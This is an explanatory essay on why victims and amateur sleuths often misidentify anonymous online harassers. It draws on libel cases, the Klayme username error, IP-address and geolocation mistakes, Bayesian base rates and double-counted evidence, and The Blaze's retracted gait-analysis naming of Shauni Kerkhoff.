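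A victim can unintentionally help the sender pose as someone else. Once Hanna has told half the school that she suspects Joel, the sender knows whom to imitate. If the messages start to sound like him the following week, Hanna will probably feel proved right. But her suspicion may have caused the change, just as it may have caused Joel's nervousness.

If Joel is guilty, he can also claim that someone framed him by planting every clue, and nothing in the text of the messages could refute him. It helps to ask how much control the sender had over each piece of evidence. The mother in Beal City could choose her slang, and for a long time she hid her number from the people she was texting, but she could not edit the app company's records.

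### The case against Matthew Garrett

Most victims never present their evidence in a form others can examine. Roy and Rianne Schestowitz did, at least in part, because the man they accused took them to court.

The Schestowitzes are a married couple in Manchester who run two websites, Techrights and Tuxmachines, about free software, which anyone may use, change and share. Around 2023 somebody began attacking them on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old text-chat system, through sock-puppet accounts, which use false names to hide who controls them. The couple became convinced that the attacker was Matthew Garrett, a well-known software engineer in the same movement. They published 24 articles accusing him of the campaign, which Simkins' *“Free software” activist wins libel claim over alleged responsibility for harassment campaign* (2026) dates to August and September 2023. The articles accused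 him of cybercrime, hate crime, blackmail and threats, and of habitually using illegal drugs.

Garrett sued for libel in April 2024. The couple replied that the articles were true and counterclaimed for harassment. They argued that the court should infer from several facts that he controlled the accounts.

One was an incident from a few years earlier, when Garrett had registered two borrowed names online. He said he had done so openly, to make a satirical point about the person who normally used them, and that this person knew. Roy Schestowitz took it as a sign that Garrett was inclined to use sock puppets. The judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, thought a public joke was quite different from secretly using accounts to post illegal or offensive material. Even if the incident had shown a fondness for false names, many people on IRC have used more than one name, and nearly all of them had nothing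 to do with this dispute.

The couple also pointed to messages that Garrett accepted he had written, and to a similarity in writing style. But only their claim about dropped connections seemed to link him technically to the abuse. On 28 April 2023, Garrett's account and one of the abusive accounts disappeared from the chat, apparently at the same time. In their written defence, the couple argued that a coincidence was so unlikely that the natural inference was that one person was using both accounts.

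Garrett (2025) explains in *How did IRC ping timeouts end up in a lawsuit?* why this isn't proof, though it would sound like proof to many readers. The public log listed the two departures in adjacent minutes, 09:52 and 09:53, but it also recorded the times to the second, which were 11 seconds apart.

That gap does not settle the question either way, because the time of a disconnection depended on when the user's program had last sent something, as well as on when its connection failed. After 90 seconds of silence from a program, the server sent it a ping, a short signal to check whether it was still connected. After 150 seconds of silence in total, the server disconnected it. In one of Garrett's examples, two programs run on the same machine and somebody pulls out the network cable. Both lose their connection at the same instant, but the server drops them 88 seconds apart. In another, two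 programs lose their connections more than a minute apart, and the server drops them in the same second.

An 11-second gap would be unsurprising if one person had been running both accounts, but also if two unrelated people had happened to lose their connections at around the same time, or if one network fault had cut them both off.

Garrett found several other occasions on which the abusive account and another user dropped out within 90 seconds of each other. In one case, the other user was Roy Schestowitz, and the gap was 40 seconds. The couple's reasoning would therefore also identify Schestowitz as the person harassing him and his wife. Garrett had an obvious interest in reaching this result, but other people can check the logged times. The couple would have had a much stronger argument if Garrett and the abusive account had dropped out together 20 times and no other user had done so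 more than once or twice.

The court did not fully examine any of this at the trial in October 2025. In England, each side must give the other its witnesses' written statements before trial. The Schestowitzes served none, so they could cross-examine Garrett and argue their case but could not introduce evidence of their own. FOSS Force's *Matthew Garrett Wins £70K Libel Judgment Against Techrights Publishers* (2025) quotes the judge's record that Roy Schestowitz described representing themselves as a deliberate decision "on financial grounds".

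The judge ruled against them on 20 November. She wrote that they had "found it entirely straightforward to convince themselves" that Garrett was behind the abuse, but had offered no evidence of it. According to Simkins's report of the ruling, their suspicions were explained but could not support a defence of truth. She awarded Garrett £70,000 and dismissed the counterclaim because the couple hadn't shown that he was responsible for what had happened to them. 5RB's *High Court condemns ‘unsubstantiated character assassination’ in £70,000 libel judgment*, a note from his barrister's chambers, adds that she thought an injunction appropriate. Garrett says that on 1 December a judge refused Rianne Schestowitz permission to appeal.

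Nothing that came out of the case is a reason to go on suspecting Garrett of sending the abuse. In English libel law, the person who made the allegation has to prove it, and a defendant who brings no evidence will almost certainly lose, so the couple's failure to prove that Garrett did it doesn't by itself prove that he didn't. But he denied it in the witness box, where the couple could question him, and the judge found him a straightforward witness. Tuxmachines (2025), on the couple's own site, contains the summary that the court ordered them to publish, which says that the allegations were not true.

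The Schestowitzes also argued that publishing had been in the public interest. For that defence they had to show that they had reasonably believed this, and the judge saw no sign that they had checked their claims. They hadn't asked Garrett for his side. If they had, he might have pointed out the 11 seconds and the time that Roy's own account dropped out. He might also have told them nothing useful, but emailing him would have taken little effort. Simkins reports that before Garrett began the claim, he asked them to take the articles down and they refused.

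### When the victim is right

Victims' suspicions can still have merit. In January 2026 an English court accepted a circumstantial case much like the ones that failed for Hardy and the Schestowitzes.

Jahangir Ali worked as a receptionist at a leisure centre in Sheffield. In April 2023 a customer, Adnan Hussain, posted two TikTok videos under his own name that accused Ali of racially abusing him. In May two more videos calling Ali a racist appeared on an anonymous account. Hussain denied running the account, and Ali had no company record showing that Hussain ran it. In *Jahangir Ali v Adnan Hussain*, Vassall-Adams (2026) nevertheless found it more likely than not that Hussain had published all four videos.

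Some of Ali's evidence would have been weak on its own. The anonymous videos used footage that Hussain had filmed, with the same lettering and song as his own videos, but Hussain said that anyone could have copied these, and the judge assumed he was right. The anonymous account followed only 15 others, including Hussain's, which is consistent with either Hussain or a fan of his running it.

The evidence of motive was better. After the first videos, the leisure centre told Hussain that his membership would stay frozen while they were online. He promised not to upload the video again, but asked for an assurance that the centre wouldn't hold him responsible if somebody else did. A few weeks later it reappeared, apparently posted by somebody else. Hussain argued that he didn't need an anonymous account, since he already had a popular one. The judge answered that his exchange with the centre gave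 him a reason to want one, because posting again under his own name would have risked his membership.

The pool of suspects was also small. Very few people can have cared enough about one receptionist in Sheffield to open an account and accuse him of racism, twice, using someone else's footage. Because the dispute was almost private, "Who dislikes me?" was a much more useful question for Ali than for Marieke Hardy, whom thousands of Australians may have disliked. The account also disappeared within weeks of a letter from Ali's solicitors, although the judge treated that as one more supporting detail, not the main point.

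"More likely than not" is the ordinary standard in a civil case, and it leaves room for error. But someone reached that conclusion after hearing Hussain's answer to each item. Hardy and the Schestowitzes published without letting their suspects answer first.

A pattern across many victims can narrow the pool of suspects more than one person's experience can. From about 2018, anonymous posts on complaint websites accused members of the Babcock family, in Canada and England, of being thieves, frauds and paedophiles. The family came to suspect Nadire Atas. Guy Babcock's father had employed her in his property business in the early 1990s and then dismissed her. She denied writing the posts.

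On its own, a sacking some 25 years earlier is a poor reason to suspect anybody. Most long-time business owners have sacked someone, and hardly any of the people they sacked are still pursuing the owner's relatives a generation later. But similar posts attacked many people outside the family, including lawyers who had acted against Atas in unrelated disputes, and those lawyers' relatives. The Babcocks and each of the lawyers could have had other enemies, but it is much harder to think of another person with a grudge against all of them. In January 2021 an Ontario judge found Atas responsible for the campaign.

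Similarly, if two other pupils are receiving messages from the same sender, Hanna could ask who has quarrelled with all three of them. The three would need to write down their suspects separately before comparing them, because otherwise the first name mentioned may influence the others' answers.

In Pew Research Center surveys of American adults in 2014 and 2017, about half of those who had been harassed online said the latest incident involved a stranger or someone whose real identity they didn't know. Roughly half, then, knew who it was. These figures are around a decade old, but they are a good reason not to dismiss a victim who says she knows her harasser.

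The surveys are a much weaker reason to believe that a victim has named the right person. Many people who said they knew their harasser will have meant a colleague or former partner who abused them openly, so they didn't have to work out who it was. The surveys also recorded what people believed without checking whether they were right. Marieke Hardy would presumably have told a pollster on 9 November 2011 that she knew who her harasser was. To judge how far to trust a victim's suspicion of an anonymous sender, we would need to follow up many such suspicions and count how many were correct. Cases that reach court or the newspapers can't replace that count, because reporters are more interested in a celebrity's mistake or a guilty mother than in a victim who guessed right.

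### Believing the victim about the attack

When Hanna tells her friends that Joel is sending her abuse, she can prove that she is receiving it by showing them her phone. But she is inferring that Joel is the sender, and being the target gives her no evidence of that beyond the clues she can describe.

Friends often feel that they must accept both Hanna's suffering and her claim that Joel is the attacker, or neither. If they question whether it was Joel, Hanna may think they doubt that she is suffering or are taking his side. Anyone who has noticed a gap in the argument is therefore under pressure to keep quiet. The people who speak up are then more likely to be those who agree with her, and their agreement adds no evidence. An AI system that tells her what she already believes would add none either.

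In Garrett's case, Collins Rice described the abuse of Rianne Schestowitz as truly appalling, said that the couple had done nothing to deserve it, and accepted that their anger was justified. In the same judgment, she found that they had no basis for blaming Garrett. A friend could similarly tell Hanna that the messages are vile, that she should not have to put up with them, and that Joel might not be the one sending them.

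People can also make the opposite mistake of deciding that a victim who named the wrong person invented or exaggerated the attack. Hardy was wrong about Meggitt, but someone had been writing about her for more than five years. Justinian found that the hate blog, which had disappeared for a while, was back online in late December 2011, the week after she apologised.

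## Names, usernames and internet addresses that point to the wrong person

An identifier is information used to pick out one person or thing among many, such as a name, a username or an internet address. Hanna's accusation relied on two, a gaming account and the name Joel. A match leads only to whatever the identifier picks out, which often isn't one person. Even so, identifiers feel like firmer evidence than a grudge or a favourite insult, because they either match or they don't.

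| Identifier | What it picks out |
|---|---|
| First name and surname | Everyone who has that name |
| Username | One account on one service, at a given time |
| Internet address with an exact time | One internet connection, which a household or many households may share |
| Location looked up from an internet address | An estimated area, sometimes as large as a country |

An accuser who has the correct name, username or internet address can still choose the wrong person among several who fit it. If someone misread or mistyped the identifier, the accuser can trace it correctly and reach a stranger.

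### People with the same name

In September 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe filed a civil lawsuit that accused seven men of a sexual assault at Cornell University in 2024. Her allegations are unproven, and by mid-October none of the men had been charged. Strangers searched for the men online, and many of the people they found and threatened only shared a name with one of the seven.

Strangers mistook an engineering student at the University of Pennsylvania, who had never attended Cornell, for a Cornell rape suspect with the same name. They found his phone number, sent him abuse and threatened his friends and family, according to *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, 2026). He changed his LinkedIn profile to say "I do NOT go to Cornell." An Indonesian man with the same name made a similar appeal on TikTok, according to *Online ‘witch hunt’ sweeps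 up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Searching for a name brings up people who have that name and a public profile. The man in the lawsuit may not be among them, particularly if he has taken his profiles down. The most visible person with that name then gets the threats. Most searchers had few verified details about the accused man to compare with a profile.

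A second matching detail helps identify someone only if the other candidates don't share it. Another man with the same name did attend Cornell, so a searcher who checked both the name and the university would have become more confident in the wrong person. But he had graduated in 2020, four years before the alleged assault. His LinkedIn profile listed the year, and at least one of the people who threatened him wrote to him through LinkedIn.

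Wallack and colleagues also describe a Marine Corps sergeant who has the same name as one of the seven men, and whose home address was included in court documents by mistake. His family received threats, and his mother said that when they told callers they had the wrong person, the callers accused them of lying. The judge sealed several documents. The court file had pointed to the wrong man, just as the search results did, though anyone who took the address from it could reasonably have thought it more reliable.

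Group membership identifies a person even less precisely. Some people posted a list of members of the accused men's fraternity. A lawyer for several former members says that his clients graduated before the alleged assault and had nothing to do with it, and that some have received death threats.

Searchers could have cleared most of these people by finding a fact about the accused man that a namesake probably wouldn't share, such as being a student at Cornell in 2024, and checking whether it was true of the person in the profile. When nobody knows such a fact, a searcher can't tell from the name alone which person it refers to. Hanna could begin by asking her friend which Joel he meant, and how he knew.

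### One missing underscore

Usernames are more exact than names, because a service normally lets only one account hold a given username at a time. But this helps only if the username is copied in full. A police officer in Wisconsin left one character out of a username, and Brandon Klayme, a young man from Dartmouth, Nova Scotia, went to prison for 18 months.

In 2018 a man who called himself Jay groomed a 12-year-old girl in Wisconsin through the messaging app Kik. Her mother found images on the girl's phone and gave it to the police, who extracted 125 messages. The investigation then went as follows:

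1. The messages came from the Kik account `fus__ro_dah`, with two underscores after "fus".
2. The police subpoena asked Kik about `fus_ro_dah`, with one underscore after "fus".
3. Kik supplied the details of the account in the subpoena, which was Klayme's, including his email address.
4. Google supplied an internet address from which Klayme had used its services in December 2018.
5. Bell Aliant, an internet provider that Clubic's *À un caractère près, la police s'est trompée de nom d'utilisateur* names, matched that address to a subscriber, which took the police to Klayme's family home.

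Only the second step was wrong. *How an Underscore Sent an Innocent Man to Jail* (Christian, 2026) points out that the later records may all have been accurate, but they confirmed the identity of the man the police were already looking at. To someone reading the file, three companies seemed to corroborate one another, but their records would have agreed just as well about anyone whose username the officer had typed by mistake.

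The Google record showed only that Klayme had used Google that December. It looks particularly damaging because the date falls within the months of the offences, but Kik is separate from Google. According to the appeal decision, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Nova Scotia Court of Appeal Overturns Case*, there was "no evidence that Mr. Klayme's Google account was used to communicate" with the girl.

The police had evidence that didn't depend on the username. When officers in Halifax searched Klayme's home and seized his phones and laptops, they found no messages to the girl, no images of her and no activity on his Kik account during the months in question. Klayme said he had not used Kik since 2012. The police also had a voice message and an interview in which the girl described the man. A judge nevertheless convicted Klayme in 2023 and sentenced him in January 2024 to 18 months in prison followed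 by 18 months of probation.

It is hard to say why nobody stopped. Klayme's trial lawyers called no evidence. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, suggests that once people take the account records as irrefutable, they start to see empty devices as a sign that someone carefully deleted everything. That is a guess about how the court reasoned, though it would explain a lot. Klayme's denials didn't help him. The sentencing decision recorded that he "took no responsibility", although Christian, a law professor, notes that the judge did not formally count this against him.

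A new lawyer found the discrepancy while preparing Klayme's appeal. The lawyer says in *Police Mix Up Usernames, Man Spends 18 Months in Prison* (Brown, 2026) that it was "readily apparent" in the printouts of the messages. Both usernames had been in the trial evidence. On 23 July 2026, in *R v Klayme*, the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal acquitted Klayme. It went further than an ordinary acquittal by calling him "factually innocent" and saying that he "should never have been charged, let alone convicted". CTV News reports the court also found that the correct username would have led to someone whose first name is Jay and whose internet address appears to be in California.

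The decision also said there was no evidence explaining how the mismatch went unnoticed. Narcity's *N.S. attorney general wants answers after innocent man serves 18 months* reports that the province's attorney general has asked prosecutors for a briefing and not ruled out a public inquiry.

The police made this mistake, and their investigative powers, which Hanna lacks, did not correct it. The company records made a false case look stronger, and the prosecution went ahead even after the search of Klayme's devices pointed to innocence. An amateur who starts from the wrong username will also reach the wrong person, probably with less paperwork. The paperwork eventually saved Klayme, because a lawyer could compare the original messages with the subpoena. Nobody can make that comparison when an amateur keeps only her conclusion.

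Two people can independently choose almost the same odd username. "Fus ro dah" is a shout in the dragon language of *Skyrim*, a video game that tens of millions of people have played. Fortuna, who investigates computer intrusions, says in *The underscore that destroyed a life, and what it says about us* that a player would find the phrase about as generic as "admin". Near-copies are more common because only one account can hold each username, so a player who finds the phrase taken may add an underscore. Fortuna advises people to delete old accounts so that they can't surface in an inquiry years later. This might help a little, but innocent people would have to guard against a stranger's typing error.

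Amateurs often search for the same username on other services, which is riskier than what the Wisconsin police did. A username is unique only within a service, so the person using `fus_ro_dah` on Kik may have no connection to the person using it on a gaming site. Some services also let people change usernames and later give the old ones to other users. Display names, which many apps show in larger letters than usernames, usually don't have to be unique, so anyone can use the same one as Joel.

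Christian recommends that investigators verify the exact characters, which here meant comparing the subpoena with the printout. Copying a username electronically is safer than retyping it, especially because a capital I and a small L can look identical on a screen. He also argues that investigators must reconsider their theory when a suspect's devices contain none of the expected material. This can catch an error even after everyone has stopped checking the spelling. If an account sent nothing while the messages were arriving, it is the wrong account, unless the service's records are incomplete.

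### Who was using an internet address

Every device that contacts a website uses an IP (internet protocol) address, a number that tells the network where to send the reply. That number can lead to the person who holds the internet account even when someone else was using the connection.

When a customer's router connects, the internet provider lends it an address, which all the phones, laptops and televisions in the home share. An abusive message sent to a website therefore comes from the same address whether the sender was the father who pays the bill, his daughter, a lodger or a neighbour who knows the wifi password.

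Far more people than one household can share an IP address. The older form of IP address, still widely used, allows only about 4.3 billion combinations, too few for the world's devices, so many providers, especially mobile networks, put large numbers of customers behind one address at the same time. To tell these customers apart, the provider may need the port number, an extra number attached to each connection, as well as the address and the exact time. Many websites don't record the port number.

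An internet provider may also assign an address to a customer only briefly. After the customer's router restarts, or when the assignment expires, the provider may give the address to another customer. Identifying the customer behind an address therefore requires the correct time of use.

Suppose an app's records show that a threat came from a certain internet address at 20:30 on 12 June in coordinated universal time (UTC), which many computer systems use. London clocks are an hour ahead of UTC in summer. An officer in London overlooks this and asks the provider who had the address at 20:30 local time, which is 19:30 UTC. The provider correctly names a retired couple, whose router held the address until 20:00 UTC. By 20:30 UTC, when the threat was sent, the provider had reassigned the address to a student house. The same mistake would have done no harm in January, when London time and UTC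 are the same, so an office could make it all winter without noticing.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how UK authorities obtain communications records. Its report on 2017 found that the biggest cause of error was investigators submitting the wrong phone number, IP address or similar detail. One wrong digit can return someone else's data. Trained staff called single points of contact, who request the records from companies for investigators, accounted for 43.6% of errors, partly because they still typed so much by hand.

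The 43.6% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often a request goes wrong. Authorities and companies reported the vast majority of the errors themselves, so the figures leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, including any like the missing underscore.

One error in the 2017 report came from a grooming investigation. Officers had three IP addresses, with dates and times, that all belonged to the same customer account. A member of staff typed the wrong account number for the third, so two results identified one customer and the third identified somebody else in the same police area. IPCO records that staff sent the local force both postal addresses even though the results conflicted. Someone should have rechecked the third entry at that point. If the officers had asked about only that IP address, there would have been no conflicting result to alert them to the error.

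IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* treats an error as potentially serious if it leads to a visit, a search warrant or an arrest, or if one authority tells another that somebody is a suspect. One of the serious errors it lists for 2019 is a copying mistake in tracing an IP address, again in a grooming case. The data can also be wrong before it reaches any official. IPCO describes a fault at an overseas social networking site that put potentially incorrect data into nine reports to UK authorities, who had to investigate all nine. These examples are several years old, but IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* (2025) still has an annex for serious errors.

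Even a correct lookup of an IP address identifies only the subscriber, the person whose name is on the account. In *Cobbler Nevada v Gonzales* (2018), a film company had traced illegal sharing of its film *The Cobbler* to an IP address and sued the subscriber, Thomas Gonzales. He ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could use the connection. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that being the registered subscriber was not enough, by itself, to support a claim that he had infringed copyright.

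The ruling concerned what a copyright owner must allege to sue, so subscriber records can still be a good reason to ask questions at a particular address. Those questions have to include who else lives there, who visits and who has the password.

Investigators can catch most of these errors by checking the address, time and time zone against the original log, then asking the internet provider about several messages sent on different days. If the address changed hands between those messages, a wrong time zone would probably lead to different customers. Several messages that lead to the same household are much better evidence than one, provided that investigators return to the log for each lookup. Even then, a typing error or faulty clock that affected every lookup can make them all point to the same wrong household.

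### Where an internet address seems to be

Hanna cannot ask a provider to identify its subscriber. If she learned an IP address connected with the messages, she would probably enter it into a free website that shows a location on a map.

An internet address doesn't contain a location, so companies estimate one by combining sources such as registry records, information from providers and network measurements. The estimates are usually good for the country but much less reliable for the town. A mobile customer may appear to be in the city where the phone company connects its network to the rest of the internet. Someone using a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through another computer, appears to be wherever that computer is.

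A map makes an estimated location look more precise than it is, because even a vague location has to be shown at some point on it. MaxMind, which sells IP location data, used a default point near the middle of the United States for addresses that it could trace only to the country. The point fell on a farm near Potwin, Kansas. When the journalist Kashmir Hill traced the problem in 2016, the company's data placed more than 600 million IP addresses there.

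For years, federal agents, ambulance crews looking for suicidal veterans and police looking for runaway children had visited the people on the farm, and strangers had accused them of fraud. The visitors had all mistaken a default point that meant only "somewhere in the United States" for a specific address. MaxMind told Hill that it had only ever advertised its data as accurate to the city or postcode. After she contacted the company, it moved the default point to the middle of a lake.

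Checking the size of the estimated area would have exposed the mistake. Some services give a radius around the point, and if that radius is hundreds of miles, the marker is no evidence about the house beneath it. A sheriff who noticed that unrelated complaints from all over the country led to the same farm could also have suspected the map before suspecting the family.

Hanna would learn little even if the lookup gave the right town, because Joel and nearly all the other pupils live there. If the lookup showed a city 200 miles away, that wouldn't clear Joel, because his phone company might connect to the internet there.

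## What a match proves: base rates, match scores and evidence counted twice

A clue that fits nearly every pupil, like an internet address in Hanna's town, barely changes the chance that Joel sent the messages. A rarer match would change it more. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the size of the change, which is often far from what people would guess.

### From a match to a probability

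Suppose one of Hanna's friends has a program that compares the abusive messages with a pupil's schoolwork and either flags the pupil as a match or doesn't. It flags the true author 90% of the time and an innocent pupil 5% of the time. (These rates are invented, and real methods of comparing writing have their own.)

If the program flags Joel, there are two possibilities, and we can get the probability of each by multiplying:

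- Joel is the author and the program caught him: P(author) × P(flag if author)
- Joel is innocent and this is a false match: P(innocent) × P(flag if innocent)

Dividing the probability that he is a guilty match by the probability that he is a false one gives the odds that he is the author, now that the program has flagged him:

odds after the flag = [P(author) ÷ P(innocent)] × [P(flag if author) ÷ P(flag if innocent)]

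This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. P(author) ÷ P(innocent) is the base rate written as odds, and it doesn't depend on the program. The likelihood ratio, P(flag if author) ÷ P(flag if innocent), is the same whatever else Hanna knows about Joel. Here it is 90 ÷ 5, so a flag multiplies the odds that Joel is the author by 18.

Now suppose Hanna knows only that the sender is one of the other 499 pupils, so her friend runs the program on all of them. It will probably flag the author, but it will also flag about 25 of the 498 innocent pupils. That gives around 26 names, at most one of them right, and each flagged pupil has about a 3.5% chance of being the author.

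A flag means much more if there was already a separate reason to suspect the pupil:

| What Hanna knew before the flag | Odds before | Odds after | Chance that the flagged pupil is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the sender is one of 499 pupils | 1 to 498 | 18 to 498 | about 3.5% |
| Separate evidence put this pupil at 5% | 1 to 19 | 18 to 19 | about 49% |
| Separate evidence put this pupil at 30% | 3 to 7 | 54 to 7 | about 89% |

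Hanna might give Joel a 5% starting probability of being the sender if he was one of only 20 people who had heard about the chemistry lesson the sender mocked, and she had no reason to suspect any one of them more than the others. She can't justify that figure merely because he was the first person she thought of.

In the search of the whole school, a flagged pupil has about a 96.5% chance of being innocent, even though the program flags only 5% of innocent pupils. Her friend may confuse the two figures and conclude that a flagged pupil must be 95% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann, two psychologists who studied how people interpret statistics in criminal trials, called this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987.

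A better program would help, but mainly if it made fewer false matches. If it caught the author every time and still flagged 5% of innocent pupils, a pupil flagged in the whole-school search would have a 3.9% chance of being guilty, hardly better than before. If it still missed one author in ten but flagged only 1% of innocent pupils, the chance would be about 15%. The false-match rate is therefore more important than how often a method catches the right person, and people who advertise only the second figure leave it out.

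All of this assumes the sender is a pupil. If there is a 20% chance the sender is an outsider, the 3.5% falls to about 2.8%.

The program's result can also count in Joel's favour. If he starts with a 5% chance of being the author and the program doesn't flag him, that chance drops to about 0.5%. Hanna should accept this result as readily as she would accept a match. It is also the more likely result, because with a 5% starting chance, there is only about a 9% chance that the program will flag him.

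### One clue counted twice

Suppose Joel starts at 5% because of the chemistry lesson. Hanna rereads the messages and decides they sound like him. To keep the sums simple, assume she is exactly as accurate as the program, with the same 90% and 5%. Her impression then takes Joel from 5% to 49%.

Her friend now runs the program, and it flags Joel too. Hanna multiplies the odds by 18 again, which gives 324 to 19, or about 94%, and she feels ready to name him. The 94% is wrong, though each step looks like a correct use of Bayes' rule. Hanna's suspicion and the program's match both rest on the way Joel writes, so she has counted the same evidence twice.

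The mistake is using the 5% a second time. That figure applies to innocent pupils in general, but Hanna picked Joel out because he sounds like the sender. If he is innocent, he is one of the few innocent pupils who happen to write that way, and the program will flag most of them. If it looks at exactly the features she noticed, it will flag all of them, the likelihood ratio will be 1, and the probability that Joel is the sender will stay at 49%.

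Usually the overlap is partial, because a program can count things a reader misses. Suppose it flags 60% of the innocent pupils who already sound like the sender, and still flags the author 90% of the time. Its flag then multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability that Joel is the author from 49% to about 59%. The check was worth running, but it gave far less support than Hanna thought.

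This double counting happens whenever a style check "confirms" a suspicion that came from the style. Hanna can avoid it by counting the style only once, using either her own impression or the program, whichever has the better record. She also has to keep the style out of the starting figure. If she put Joel on her list partly because he sounds like the messages, the 5% already includes the style evidence, and even the 49% is too high.

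Relying on other people's agreement can also count the same clue twice. If five friends say the messages sound like Joel, they have probably all noticed the same odd insult.

### A 94% match to the pipe bomber

On the evening of 5 January 2021, someone in a hooded top and a face mask left two pipe bombs near the Democratic and Republican party headquarters in Washington. Neither exploded. The FBI had still not announced a suspect when, on 8 November 2025, the conservative news site The Blaze published *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber*, which named Shauni Kerkhoff. She had been on duty at the Capitol during the riot of 6 January and later took a security job at the CIA.

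The evidence against Kerkhoff was her walk. An unnamed analyst compared video of the bomber in an alley with security footage of her at the Capitol the next day, using software that measures knee bend, hip extension, speed, step length, cadence and variation between steps. The software rated them a 94% match. The analyst thought he could see things that the program had difficulty detecting, and he put the figure closer to 98%.

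The 94% was a match score, which described how alike two walks were on a scale chosen by the software's makers. Many readers would take it as the probability that Kerkhoff was the bomber, but to calculate that, they would need to know how often two clips of the same person score that high, how often clips of two different people do, and how likely Kerkhoff was to be the bomber before anyone compared the clips. The Blaze published none of these figures.

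Suppose the test had been so good that only one adult in 1,000 would have scored 94% or more against the bomber's video. Among a million adults in and around Washington, about 1,000 would still have matched. If one in 20 would have scored that high, as with Hanna's program, about 50,000 would have matched.

The 98% is harder to interpret. The Blaze described it as a combination of the software's result and human judgment, so it reflects the analyst's greater confidence after looking at the same videos, not a second measurement. Even Volpe, whose newsletter post *The Unknown* calls the article irresponsible, treated the two figures as separate gait analyses and wrote that relying on them might be enough to protect the site in court.

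The suspicion had also begun with her walk. Two weeks before publication, The Blaze had asked intelligence officials about Kerkhoff because of her "distinctive walk", slight limp and height, among other things. One of the two reporters, Steve Baker, later told the New York Times that he had no bias and had simply compared two people whose walks looked alike to him on video. Law&Crime's *Fired 'investigative reporter' behind 'made up' Jan. 6 bombshell is posting through* cites the remark as an example of how publicly he has stood by the story. He may well be sincere. But if he picked Kerkhoff because she walked like the bomber, he repeated Hanna's mistake with a different clue, because he should have expected software that compares walks to rate her as similar even if she was innocent.

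As confirmation, the story then reported that two other people familiar with gait analysis agreed with the match after viewing the comparison, as did several intelligence sources. They had all looked at the same clips or the same results, so none of them could have noticed if the method couldn't tell Kerkhoff from other people with a similar walk.

The FBI's interest in Kerkhoff looked more independent. The Blaze reported that the bureau seemed to be closing in on her and that officers appeared to be watching her home. But according to The Bulwark's *Lawsuit*, Kerkhoff alleges that Baker had already shared his findings with the staff of the Director of National Intelligence, whose office then drafted a memo about her. Two FBI agents questioned her on 6 November and told her they were looking into "online chatter". She alleges that agents with drawn guns and bomb-sniffing dogs searched her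 home that day while a helicopter flew overhead. In her complaint, quoted in The Blaze's *Former Capitol Police Officer Shauni Kerkhoff files lawsuit against Blaze Media* (2026), she says the defendants then cited the investigation, "which their own actions had caused", as independent corroboration. If that is right, the police interest resulted from the match score and did not independently support it, just as a rumour about Joel would not support Hanna's suspicion if it had started with her.

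Kerkhoff also had an alibi. Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case* cites a CBS News report, published the week after The Blaze's story, that she had video of herself playing with her puppies at home while the bomber was out. If the time on the video is right, the video outweighs any match score, because she could not have been in both places. Kerkhoff says The Blaze never contacted her before publishing. A phone call to her might have turned up the video.

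### How well people can recognise a walk

Courts have heard expert evidence about gait since at least 2000, when a British court admitted it. Gait evidence is appealing because a camera can record someone's walk even when a mask hides the face.

The Debrief's *How Reliable Is Forensic Gait Analysis?* summarises a May 2025 review by University of Seville researchers of nine studies from 1999 to 2024. Measurements of joint angles, similar to those The Blaze's software made, gave useful data in laboratories but inconsistent results with ordinary cameras, lighting and viewpoints. Trained experts who looked for particular features of a walk did better, so the analyst may have been right to trust his eye over the program. But The Blaze did not name him, and readers had no way to check his training or how often he had been right before. Volpe reports in *The Unknown special report* that Baker said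 several places had turned the job down, and that he would not reveal who eventually did it.

The best-known method in the review is the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool, a checklist for experts. In tests, it scored about 79% for repeatability (whether an analyst gets the same result twice) and 73% for reproducibility (whether different analysts agree). Neither score measures the share of suspects the experts identified correctly, because two analysts can agree and both be wrong. The experts were also watching computer-generated figures, which are much easier to see than a person in baggy clothes on a street at night.

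One person's walk also varies with mood and clothing, so a guilty person can fail to match. And nobody has shown that each person's walk is unique. The Seville researchers concluded that an expert can't tell a court that no one else walks in a similar way. They still think gait can be useful alongside other evidence. The American Bar Association likewise cautioned in 2023, according to Straight Arrow News, that gait can corroborate other evidence about a suspect but can't identify one. In Kerkhoff's case there was very little other evidence to corroborate. The Blaze pointed to her height and to a limp from an old football injury, but she says she recovered fully and has no limp.

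### The retraction and the two court cases

On 4 December 2025, the FBI arrested Brian Cole Jr., a Virginia man, for planting the bombs. The Blaze retracted its story. In the retraction, which Law&Crime reproduces, it maintained that it had published in good faith and that its sources stood by their accounts, but accepted that fairness and accuracy required withdrawing the article.

Kerkhoff sued for defamation in a federal court in Virginia on 21 April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze over suggestion she planted Jan. 6 pipe* (2026) lists the defendants as Blaze Media, Baker, his co-author Joseph Hanneman and the pair's new company. By then Baker no longer worked for The Blaze. Kerkhoff says the CIA put her on leave during the investigation, though she has since returned to work there.

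Michael Grygiel, Blaze Media's lawyer, calls the lawsuit meritless. He argues that the story was valid reporting on a matter of public concern, protected by the First Amendment and by a Virginia law against suits that stifle public debate. He says that intelligence sources had confirmed Kerkhoff was a 94% match, and that the site withdrew the story once the authorities charged someone else. He also points to court filings by Cole's lawyers, who claim that the FBI had Kerkhoff under surveillance as a person of interest and that she failed a lie-detector test two days before publication.

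Kerkhoff confirms that she took the polygraph test but doesn't give the result in her complaint. Her lawyer during the investigation told the New York Times that polygraphs are too unreliable for courts to accept as evidence, as quoted in Townhall's *Why the Woman Initially Identified as the J6 Pipe Bomber Will Remain* (2026). She says she took the test on the evening after the search of her home. An innocent person might well show signs of stress then, so failing would have been weak evidence against her, and the FBI later cleared her.

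Baker missed the deadline to respond to the lawsuit and went into default, according to Volpe's *Steve Baker lashes out*. In July 2026 his lawyers were asking the judge to set the default aside. Volpe, who has quarrelled with Baker, expected them to succeed but thought Kerkhoff would eventually win the case. No court has yet decided whether the story defamed her.

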